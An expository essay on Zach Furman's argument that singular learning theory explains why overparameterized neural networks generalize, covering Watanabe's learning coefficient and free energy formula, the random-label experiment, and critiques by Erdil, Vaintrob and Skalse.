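# Zach Furman's argument that singular learning theory explains why deep learning generalizes

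## The generalization puzzle and Furman's answer in outline

Zach Furman, who co-wrote the main papers on measuring degeneracy in trained neural networks, has proposed an explanation of why such networks work on data they were not trained on. He argues that a network's weights can move in many directions without changing what the network does, and that learning favours the solutions with the most freedom of this kind. In his view, those solutions amount to simple programs, which work on new data because real tasks tend to have simple solutions. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings can compute the same function.

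The puzzle is why overparameterized networks generalize. These networks have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, including by memorizing it. A network generalizes if it performs about as well on unseen data from the same source as on its training data. Classical statistics gives little reason to expect this of overparameterized networks, but large networks very often generalize in practice.

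### How a network learns

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each complete setting of the weights, $w$, determines the input-output function $f_w$ that the network computes. The parameter-function map takes $w$ to $f_w$. This map is far from one-to-one. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

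The training loss measures how badly the network does on the examples it learns from. For $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, a common choice is the mean squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2$$

The test loss is the same average over examples not used in training. A network that has only memorized its training examples has a low training loss and a high test loss. Researchers often picture the training loss as a surface over all possible weight settings, with good solutions in the valleys, and call this surface the loss landscape.

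Practitioners train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant. SGD starts from random weights, computes the direction in which the loss on a small batch of examples falls most steeply, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and repeats with another batch. Each step uses only local information about the loss landscape.

Bayesian learning involves no such journey. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, which spreads belief over all weight settings at once, and then reweights every setting by how probable it makes the training data. The result is the posterior:

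$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}$$

Here $L_n(w)$ is the average negative log-probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the correct answers. Watanabe's theorems hold for Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, and this difference is one of the weak points of Furman's argument.

Both kinds of learning depend on the weights only through the function $f_w$ that the network computes, so $L(w) = \ell(f_w)$, where $\ell$ compares a function with the data. Furman notes that $\ell$ is simple and almost always convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is a global one), and that people use the same $\ell$ to fit polynomials, which perform far worse than deep networks. He infers that whatever is special about deep learning probably lies in the parameter-function map, $w \mapsto f_w$. He grants that this inference is not conclusive, since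 it treats the choice of optimizer and its settings as secondary.

### What classical theory leads one to expect

Textbook statistics divides a model's error into bias, which arises when the model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, and variance, which arises when the model is so flexible that it fits the noise in its particular training sample. Adding flexibility lowers bias and raises variance, so the best model should have intermediate flexibility, and a model with far more flexibility than it needs to fit every training example should predict new data poorly.

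Statistical learning theory, an older and separate body of work that unhelpfully shares the initials SLT, makes the variance half of this precise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain it with a shopper who sorts mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness. Straight lines across the colour-softness plot can separate only some arrangements of good and bad fruit. Quadratic curves can separate more, and polynomials of unlimited degree have no such limit. The flexibility of a whole class of rules is its capacity. If a class has finite capacity then, given enough examples, the following holds with high probability for every rule $h$ in the class at once:

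$$\left| L_S(h) - L_D(h) \right| \le \epsilon$$

$L_S(h)$ is the rule's error rate on the sample and $L_D(h)$ its true error rate. The smaller the capacity, the tighter the guarantee.

Capacity differs from the number of parameters. For example, the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter but infinite capacity. In neural networks, however, capacity does grow with the number of weights, and a modern network has so many weights that the guarantee becomes vacuous.

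A 2016 experiment ruled out the possibility that SGD reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions the architecture can express. If SGD were limited in this way, the guarantee would apply to that subset.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again, with the same optimizer and settings. Training did not stall, even though random labels gave the networks no pattern to learn. The runs below used neither data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) nor weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

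| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

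The Inception network's test accuracy is about 14 points below its training accuracy with real labels and 90 points below with random labels, where its 10% test accuracy is what guessing among ten classes would give. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise, and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, an Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomized, and the networks picked up whatever signal remained while memorizing the rest.

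The consequence for theory is easy to miss. Between the two runs nothing differs except the labels. Any quantity that one computes from the architecture, the parameter count or the optimizer therefore has the same value in both, and cannot explain why one run generalizes and the other does not. Take Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, which is the average success of a class of functions $\mathcal{H}$ at matching random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$:

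$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\;\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\;\frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

For networks that fit random labels perfectly, this is about 1, its maximum, so the resulting bound on test error is trivial. The hope about SGD also fails, because SGD found the memorizing solutions.

Deliberate simplification does not account for the good results either. Adding both data augmentation and weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but most of the generalization was there without them.

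None of this refutes the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems guarantee good generalization only when capacity is small, and that a learner can do well without a guarantee, especially when its inductive biases happen to suit the data. But the theorems fail to explain why large neural networks generalize. Later work made this failure clearer by showing double descent, in which test error falls as a model gets larger, rises as the model becomes just able to fit all its training data, and then falls again, sometimes below the earlier minimum.

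A 2026 LessWrong retrospective is titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which its author admits is a bit of an exaggeration. One commenter there had never found the result shocking, because they had learned from the physicist E. T. Jaynes that overparameterized systems can generalize perfectly well under a full Bayesian treatment.

Since then, the usual reply to the puzzle has been that training picks out simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this reply often invokes simplicity without a theorem to support it. They know of no theorem that ties generalization to the simplicity of the one model that training returns, comparable to the classical results about the simplicity of a class of models. Furman's argument is a reply of the same kind, but it takes its measure of complexity from the geometry of the weights, and in the Bayesian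 case there are theorems about that measure.

### Where the argument is found

Furman's argument is spread across several texts. In August 2023, he commented on the LessWrong forum post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that singular learning theory (SLT) was the largest theory he had found that makes deep learning "less surprising". A year later he published exercises that teach SLT through small models, such as a bell curve whose mean is the cube of its parameter. He states the argument most fully in "Deep learning as program synthesis", a long LessWrong post from January 2026, and in his replies to readers' comments on it.

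Most of that post argues, without using SLT, that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. On this view, it resembles Solomonoff induction, an ideal, uncomputable learner that keeps every program that fits the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who have found recognizable procedures inside trained networks. In one image classifier, for instance, detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies feed a detector for cars. Furman introduces SLT only near the end, after conceding that nobody can yet say exactly what a "program" is in a space of continuous weights. He offers SLT as the likely way to make this exact, and credits the ideas behind that approach mainly to the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his students.

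Furman originally meant to write a piece for people who know algebraic geometry. The published post began as a preface to it, which he thought would take a few hours but took over a hundred. When a reader asked whether the mathematical version existed, Furman answered, "No, but hopefully in the future." As of mid-March 2026, it had not appeared among his posts.

### The argument in five premises

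Furman does not number his steps. Put together from the post, the replies and the earlier writings, they run as follows.

1. **Networks are degenerate, by an amount that depends on the solution and the data.** A weight setting is degenerate if the weights can move in some direction without changing the network's behaviour to first order. A neuron that never fires is an easy case, since the weights leading out of it can take any value. Whether it ever fires depends on the inputs as well as on the weights.
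2. **Bayesian learning favours more degenerate solutions.** Where many neighbouring weight settings do almost equally well, they fill more volume, and the posterior counts volume. Watanabe's free energy formula gives the exact trade-off between this volume and fit to the data, with a number called the learning coefficient measuring the degeneracy.
3. **More degenerate solutions are simpler effective programs.** An effective program, in Furman's usage, is the computation that a weight setting implements, and it can be much simpler than the number of parameters suggests.
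4. **SGD shares the preference.** The mechanism Furman proposes is that the gradient vanishes along degenerate directions, so that SGD has difficulty leaving a degenerate region once it is there.
5. **Real tasks have simple solutions.** This is a claim about the world and not about networks. Furman agrees with a reader that it needs an explanation of its own, and says of the learner's bias and the world's simplicity that "neither alone is enough".

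These premises would explain the results of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. When real photographs have their real labels, a fairly short program can label them correctly. The bias towards simplicity leads training to that program, which also works on new photographs because it captures something true of them. When the labels are random, no short program exists, so training ends up, despite the bias, with what is in effect a lookup table, which is no help with new photographs. On this view, extra parameters do little harm because they enlarge the set of programs that training can reach without changing the bias towards simpler ones.

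The premises do not have equal support. Watanabe proved the theorem behind premise 2. Premise 3 is much less developed, since Furman writes that a formal, geometric notion of a space of programs does not yet exist. He also warns against arguing that learning has a simplicity bias because it favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, which is close to a tautology if "simple" just means "having a low learning coefficient". Premise 4 applies a result about one kind of learning to another, and Furman thinks the two differ, though he sees a good chance that a purely Bayesian account is "like 80% of the story".

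### How firmly he holds it

Furman presents the post as "a snapshot of a hypothesis that seems increasingly hard to avoid" and as a case for formalizing it. He doesn't claim the central idea is original, and he thinks it is common among researchers at the leading AI companies but rare in print. He also acknowledges that the findings from inside networks show that networks can learn programs built from simple parts, but not that they always do or that they have a consistent bias towards simplicity.

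Furman is "strongly ready to defend" the hypothesis for supervised learning, where the training data includes correct answers, and for self-supervised learning, where the answers come from the data itself, as when a language model predicts the next word of a text. That covers standard architectures trained with SGD or similar methods on standard tasks such as image classification. He believes the hypothesis also holds for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and for image-generating diffusion models, but he has thought less about those cases and makes no strong claim about them.

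## Degeneracy, the learning coefficient and the free energy formula

Furman's first premise, that networks are degenerate by an amount that varies with the solution and the data, depends on an exact notion of degeneracy. Write $f(x \mid w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on the input $x$. In a footnote to *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman defines a weight setting $w$ as degenerate, or singular, if there is a direction $v$ in weight space such that

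$$\nabla_v f(x \mid w) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $\nabla_v$ is the rate at which the output changes as the weights begin to move along $v$.

Furman's standard example of degeneracy is a dead neuron, one that never fires. A network with a hundred neurons, ten of them dead, computes what a network of ninety could compute. Its effective size therefore depends on its weights, even though its parameter count never changes. Furman thinks something like this must happen for a network to gain or lose a subroutine while its weights change continuously. He regards dead neurons as one kind among "a whole zoo of degeneracies".

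Strictly speaking, a network is singular only relative to a data distribution. In a 2023 comment, Furman agreed that people often neglect this, but added that the parameter-function map has its own degeneracies at points where it is not even locally one-to-one. He compared these to a "menu" fixed by the architecture. The data determines which items matter, because learning moves toward weights that compute a function that fits the data. Degeneracy can therefore differ between real and random labels, whereas a capacity measure computed from the architecture alone is the same for both.

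Some degeneracy does little to make learning favor one solution over another, because it is present almost everywhere in weight space. For example, many networks use neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it never changes the function. In *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet called symmetries of this kind "boring". They are enough to prove that a network is singular, but the degeneracy that matters for learning differs between regions of weight space, because different ways of solving a task leave the weights different amounts of freedom.

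### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Counting the free directions at a point measures degeneracy only crudely. The loss may rise very slowly in a direction that is not quite free, and two directions may each be free alone but not in combination. Watanabe's learning coefficient accounts for both by measuring volume.

Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss at $w$, meaning the loss averaged over all possible data, minus its value at the best nearby setting $w^*$. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. Watanabe showed that as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero,

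$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. When $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many near-optimal settings remain even at a strict tolerance. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition within a small ball around one weight setting, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). The paper also interprets the LLC as an amount of information. When $m = 1$, halving an already small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the information needed to specify where the acceptable weights are.

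In a regular model, where every parameter matters and the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, the acceptable range in each of the $d$ directions is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The volume is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. Murfet's example of a degenerate case has ten weights, but the loss is the sum of the squares of only eight of them. Changing the other two doesn't affect the loss, so $\lambda$ falls from 5 to 4. In such simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good* (2020) presents $\lambda$ as the correct way to count a network's effective parameters.

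Two losses on the square $[-1,1]^2$ show how much difference the exponent makes. For $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $K = w_1^2 w_2^2$, the minima are the two axes, and the acceptable settings are those with $|w_1 w_2| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a cross-shaped region whose area is

$$4\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w_1}\,dw_1\right) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)$$

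| Excess loss | Area within tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Area at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ | Area at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon})$ | ½ | 2 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

The cross has about 700 times the area of the disc at the first tolerance and about 130,000 times at the second. Making the bowl a hundred times steeper would divide the disc's area by a hundred, but that changes only the constant $c$, and at a small enough tolerance the exponent matters more than any constant. The logarithm in the second formula comes from the origin, where the two lines of minima meet and the band of good settings is widest.

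The exponent need not be a multiple of one half. Lau and colleagues give the example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, for which $\lambda = \tfrac14$. But the exponent is always rational, by a deep theorem of algebraic geometry.

### The free energy formula

With the prior $\varphi$ and the average loss $L_n$ as before, the free energy of a region $W$ of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalization:

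$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\, dw$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for large $n$,

$$F_n(W) \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient there.

The second term comes from the volume law. After $n$ examples, settings with excess loss well below $1/n$ keep almost all of their weight relative to $w^*$, while those with excess loss far above $1/n$ lose almost all of it. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume of settings within tolerance $1/n$, and that volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula. The multiplicity affects only a smaller term, of order $\log\log n$.

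The formula acts as an Occam's razor, since of two regions that fit the data equally well, the one with the lower $\lambda$ gets more posterior probability. The prior doesn't have to favour simplicity for this to happen, and $\lambda$ is the same for any prior that neither vanishes nor blows up near $w^*$. In a regular model, the penalty $\lambda \log n$ becomes $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. Watanabe's formula penalizes the effective number of parameters instead of the nominal number.

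A trade-off between fit and complexity follows. Suppose region A contains a crude solution with an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda = 20$, while region B contains a perfect solution with $\lambda = 100$. Leaving out the loss that they share, their free energies are

$$F_A \approx 0.01\,n + 20 \ln n, \qquad F_B \approx 100 \ln n$$

At 10,000 examples, $F_A$ is about 284 and $F_B$ about 921, so almost all the posterior probability is in A, despite its worse fit. A stays ahead until $0.01\,n = 80 \ln n$, at about 91,400 examples. The switch is abrupt. Around that point, about 1,100 more examples shift the odds from about 150 to 1 for A to about 150 to 1 for B.

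Murfet regards such jumps between qualitatively different solutions as the main lesson of the theory, but he cautions that the formula describes only the leading terms for large $n$, and that the omitted terms could hide the jumps in practice. He and his colleagues doubted that the jumps would appear even in toy systems, but found them there when they looked.

The same coefficient governs prediction. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, cites the result in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, in answer to the criticism, made by the researcher Joar Skalse, that SLT cannot explain generalization. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected excess error of a Bayesian learner on new data approaches

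$$\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

The free energy formula gives an informal derivation of the generalization error. A Bayesian learner's loss on the next example equals the rise in free energy when that example is added to the data, so the formula's $\lambda\log n$ term contributes $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$, to the loss. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda = 500$, so with 50,000 examples its excess error is about 0.01. If $\lambda$ were 50, the excess error would be about 0.001, regardless of the number of parameters. In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman calls the learning coefficient the "correct" measure of model complexity in Bayesian learning, because it determines both the free energy and the generalization error to leading order.

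### What the theory adds to a plain count

In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil suspects that a much simpler account explains as much. Computers store weights with finitely many bits, so one can in principle count how many weight settings compute each function $f$. Let the complexity $c(f)$ be minus the logarithm of that function's share of all settings. If training behaves like a random walk that spends more time where the loss $L$ is lower, the chance that it ends at $f$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta L(f) - c(f)}$, where $\beta$ depends on the learning rate. If $c(f)$ also roughly tracks the length of the shortest program for $f$, the result resembles Solomonoff induction. Erdil asked what singular learning theory predicts that this simpler account does not.

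One commenter agreed that the idea of a map biased towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s and needs no algebraic geometry. Another proposed a test case in which a network that computes $f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2 x$ has to learn the zero function. Its loss is $\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, the cross from the table. At every point on the two axes the network computes the zero function, so a count per function cannot distinguish these points, but in SLT the posterior concentrates near the origin.

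Erdil replied that, at any finite resolution, the count does distinguish the origin from other points on the axes. If functions closer together than some threshold $\eta$ count as the same, every point within about $\sqrt{\eta}$ of the origin counts as computing zero, while the band around the rest of each axis is much thinner. He accepted that a fixed resolution does not show how the count changes as $n$ grows, but he could not see why this matters for generalization when all the points compute the same function. The commenter tentatively answered that training stops slightly short of a minimum. If it stops at $(0.01, 0.01)$, the slope $\theta_1\theta_2$ is 0.0001, but at $(0.01, 1)$ it is 0.01, a hundred times further from the target of zero.

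An answer that Furman gave in 2023 concerns calculation. The usual way to estimate the volume around a solution uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each of its main directions. For a bowl,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \frac{\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{h_1 h_2 \cdots h_d}}$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_d$ are the eigenvalues. When many of them are zero, as Furman pointed out, the formula fails, because it divides by zero. At the centre of the cross all of them are zero, yet the true area is finite and $\lambda$ describes how it scales.

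This is a good reason to want Watanabe's mathematics, but much of Erdil's objection remains. The theory can calculate what a count only defines, but both rely on the same explanatory idea, that solutions with more weight settings are favored. Erdil's penalty $c(f)$ is fixed, however, while $\lambda \log n$ grows with $n$, because with continuous weights there are always slightly wrong settings that the data hasn't ruled out yet. If the penalties in the example above were fixed at 20 and 100, B would overtake A at 8,000 examples instead of 91,400.

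Erdil also argued that if continuity were essential, networks should have generalized worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, and they did not. This is evidence against any claim that generalization depends on an infinitely fine weight space, but $\lambda$ can still serve as an approximation, since a grid of weights can reproduce the volumes well if its spacing is finer than the relevant tolerance.

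### How much data the theorem needs

Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity. Real networks have an enormous number of parameters and are trained on limited data. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorem but argues that its limit usually can't be reached, even by a Bayesian learner. In the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count.

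His second complaint is that the degeneracy must be exact. If a network can only approximate the ideal solution, the tiny mismatch may remove the singularity, and the theorem then gives the $\lambda$ of an almost regular model. Furman's teaching example, a bell curve with mean $\mu^3$, partly supports this complaint. If the true parameter is 0, then $\lambda = \tfrac16$. If it is 0.1, then $\lambda = \tfrac12$, as in a regular model. But at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the range of acceptable parameters is 0.48 wide in both cases, and the difference starts to show only at around two million examples. Until then, a learner behaves as if the degeneracy were exact, so the $\lambda$ of the nearby singularity describes it better than the theorem's value of $\tfrac12$.

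Vaintrob gives examples where, he argues, no nearby singularity helps. One is approximating a large matrix by a product of two thinner ones. The Bayesian answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in each of its main directions (they are unrelated to singular models). The SLT approximation works if some of these values are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In weight matrices from real networks, however, most of the values decline gradually, with the $i$-th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first, so no clear gap separates values that can be treated as zero from the rest. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate of growth with $n$. He concedes that matrix factorization may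 be a poor model of learning in general.

His other example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Physicists' mean-field methods, which treat the neurons as random draws from a common distribution, predict the free energy of a Bayesian network on this task, and experiments confirm the prediction. No one singular point dominates the result. The leading coefficient of the free energy is a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons and, unlike a learning coefficient, need not be rational.

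In a later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose a case meant to favour the theory. A network with 128 hidden neurons and 256 weights must learn to output zero:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} a_i \tanh(b_i x)$$

Setting every $a_i$ to zero solves the task whatever the $b_i$ are, which leaves 128 directions in which the loss can rise. Vaintrob took $\lambda$ to be half that number, 64. He then split the network's output into independent components that shrink very quickly. With $n$ examples, a learner can detect only components larger than roughly $1/n$, and their number grows only as $(\log n)^2$. With realistic amounts of data, the effective $\lambda$ is therefore far below 64. By his estimate, the true value would appear only with more data than the visible universe could hold. A sampling experiment agreed with this growth law, although Vaintrob warns that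 such measurements are "notoriously finicky".

A reader objected that the true $\lambda$ in this example is much lower than 64. Vaintrob agreed and said Watanabe had emailed him the same correction. A lower ceiling takes less data to reach, so his comparison with the universe no longer holds as stated. He maintains that the underlying problem remains, and the reader was inclined to agree for networks whose $\lambda$ keeps growing with their width. But in a two-layer linear network learning the zero function, $\lambda$ does not depend on the width.

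Vaintrob accepts much of Furman's second premise. He agrees that free energy controls generalization in Bayesian learning, that models which generalize well tend to lie in larger low-loss regions, and that researchers can usefully estimate the size of those regions by sampling. In the zero-function example, the near-optimal region is even larger than the singularity alone would suggest, which makes good generalization easier to explain. But he thinks this volume can be attributed to singularities only in very small models, of perhaps 20 parameters, and in linear and shallow quadratic models on some highly symmetric tasks. The attribution matters to Furman because he looks to the algebraic geometry of singularities for the discrete structure that would let a region of continuous weights count as a program.

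## Whether degenerate solutions are simple programs

Furman's third premise, that more degenerate solutions are simpler effective programs, is easy to prove when a learner searches over actual computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Suppose a learner treats every string of $L$ bits as a program and considers all of them equally likely. If a function's shortest program has $K$ bits, the other $L-K$ bits can take any values without affecting the result. At least $2^{L-K}$ of the $2^L$ strings therefore compute that function, which is a share of

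$$\frac{2^{L-K}}{2^L} = 2^{-K}$$

If a 20-bit program computes a function, at least about one in a million strings will compute it. For a 30-bit program, the minimum is about one in a billion. Lucius Bushnaq makes this argument in *From SLT to AIT* (2025) and points out that the prior doesn't need an explicit preference for short programs. Short programs leave more bits unused, and unused bits are a kind of degeneracy.

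Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning over all programs, with a prior that favors shorter ones. On any sequence of data, its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, roughly the length of that predictor's program. Furman prefers this guarantee to the common argument that Solomonoff induction is optimal because the data come from a short program. He considers that argument circular. Even approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

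The dispute is over Premise 3, that the counting argument also holds for networks, with free directions in weight space taking the place of unused bits.

### Why Furman puts programs between weights and functions

In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a reader named Artemy objected that a network with its weights is already a program. All networks with the same architecture also have the same length, which is the number of weights times the bits per weight. Artemy suspected that Furman was really talking about finding simple functions.

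Furman replied that there are three layers, in which the weights determine an effective program and the program computes a function. He compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration has the same length, but some circuits are far simpler than others because they leave most blocks idle. He defines a program as a computation composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without the limit on inputs, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole task.

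He keeps the middle layer because gradient descent depends only on the current implementation and the weights nearby. Two weight settings can compute the same function and still have different gradients and neighbours. For example, if the model is again $f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2 x$ and the target is now $f(x) = x$, with loss $(\theta_1\theta_2 - 1)^2$, the settings $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both compute the zero function and have the same loss. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent does not move. At $(0,1)$ the gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so the first step moves $\theta_1$ towards a solution.

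Furman also links simplicity to robustness. If many nearby weight settings implement the same computation, the computation doesn't depend on precise weight values, and the local learning coefficient measures how much the weights can vary without changing it. When a reader suggested that simplicity might just be robustness, Furman called this "basically correct".

Furman has no way to say where one program ends and another begins. A continuous path through weight space connects a program that has a given subroutine to one that lacks it. The network's behaviour changes smoothly along this path, and no point on it naturally marks where the subroutine disappears. Without such boundaries, nobody can yet measure the length of an effective program, so premise 3 is not an exact statement.

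### Programs found inside networks

Most of the evidence that networks learn programs comes from researchers who have studied their internal workings. Furman's main example is grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy that Power and colleagues reported in 2022 and Nanda and colleagues studied further in 2023. In the version Furman describes, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns addition modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It trains on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon gets all of those right, while doing no better than chance on the rest. Training continues even though the training loss is already almost as low as it can get. Then, within a few thousand steps, accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100%.

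Before the jump, the weights show little structure. Afterwards they implement an algorithm based on trigonometry:

1. The first layer places each number $a$ on a circle by computing $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$ for a few frequencies $\omega = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number.
2. The middle layers add the angles of the two inputs, using identities such as $\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$.
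3. The last layer scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ over the frequencies.

For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. With only the lowest frequency, the answers on either side would score 0.998, almost a tie. Using several frequencies makes the cosines for wrong answers largely cancel. Researchers can check each part of the algorithm by disabling it and seeing what fails.

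The stored table and the algorithm fit the training pairs about equally well, so something other than fit must have favoured the algorithm. Furman concedes in a footnote that the cause here is weight decay, and that it is unclear how far this explanation extends. The experimenters added the weight decay, so grokking can't show that degeneracy alone leads to simple programs. The 2016 image classifiers achieved most of their generalization without weight decay.

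His other main example is a 2020 study by Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They worked out what individual neurons respond to and traced the strong connections between layers. For instance, a neuron that detects dog heads takes input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and responds when these appear in the right arrangement. The same edge detectors help recognize wheels, faces and buildings. Furman expects this reuse of parts from a program but not from a lookup table.

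Furman calls the two cases an existence proof and admits that results this clean are very rare. In language models, the same methods usually explain only a small part of the network, and the rest looks messy. Many neurons, for example, respond to several unrelated things. He answers with a thought experiment about neuroscientists who study the chip in an old games console but can only measure and destroy single transistors. They would find one transistor involved in keeping the score, drawing a figure and playing a sound. The chip would look like a mess to them, even though it runs programs. He thinks the two networks are unusually legible because sparse connections in InceptionV1 and heavy regularization in the modular addition network forced their programs into a readable form.

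This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the mess is a refutation, but a network with no program inside would also look messy.

### Skalse's objection

Even if networks do learn programs, the simple ones need not be the ones with low $\lambda$. This is the main argument of Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. How degenerate a function is depends on how the weights parameterize it, and someone could choose a parameterization that makes complicated functions the most degenerate. Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights for polynomials of degree up to four:

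$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3 x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6 x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10} x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15} x^4$$

The constant $f(x) = 1$ and the curve $f(x) = x^4$ both fit the single training point $(1,1)$, and the constant is the natural guess. Skalse says $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function.

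That ranking is wrong for this model. In the first reply, Murfet noted that simple functions also leave many of the weights free, and he was not sure which function had the lower $\lambda$. Each coefficient has its own group of weights. If there is enough data to tell the polynomials apart, holding a coefficient at its target value contributes ½ to $\lambda$, however many weights are in its group. With five coefficients, $\lambda = \tfrac52$ for every polynomial in the model. The constant still has a larger near-optimal volume than $x^4$, because its multiplicity $m$ is 11 and that of $x^4$ is 7. If the single point is the only data, $\lambda$ is ½ at every solution.

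Skalse's general point survives, though, and a model with one weight is enough to make it:

$$f(x) = a^3 + (1 - a^3)\,x^2$$

Every value of $a$ fits the point $(1,1)$. At $a = 1$ the function is the constant 1 and $\lambda = \tfrac12$, while at $a = 0$ it is $x^2$ and $\lambda = \tfrac16$. The interval of $a$ where $a^3$ is within 0.001 of 0 has width 0.2, and the interval where it is within 0.001 of 1 has width about 0.0007. A learner that weights functions by parameter volume would therefore favour $x^2$ over the constant by about 300 to 1.

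Skalse concludes that a Bayesian learner's bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, and that SLT abstracts away from both. A polynomial with 500,000 parameters fitted to 50,000 points should predict badly, yet a network of the same size trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts well. Watanabe's theorems apply to both models, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

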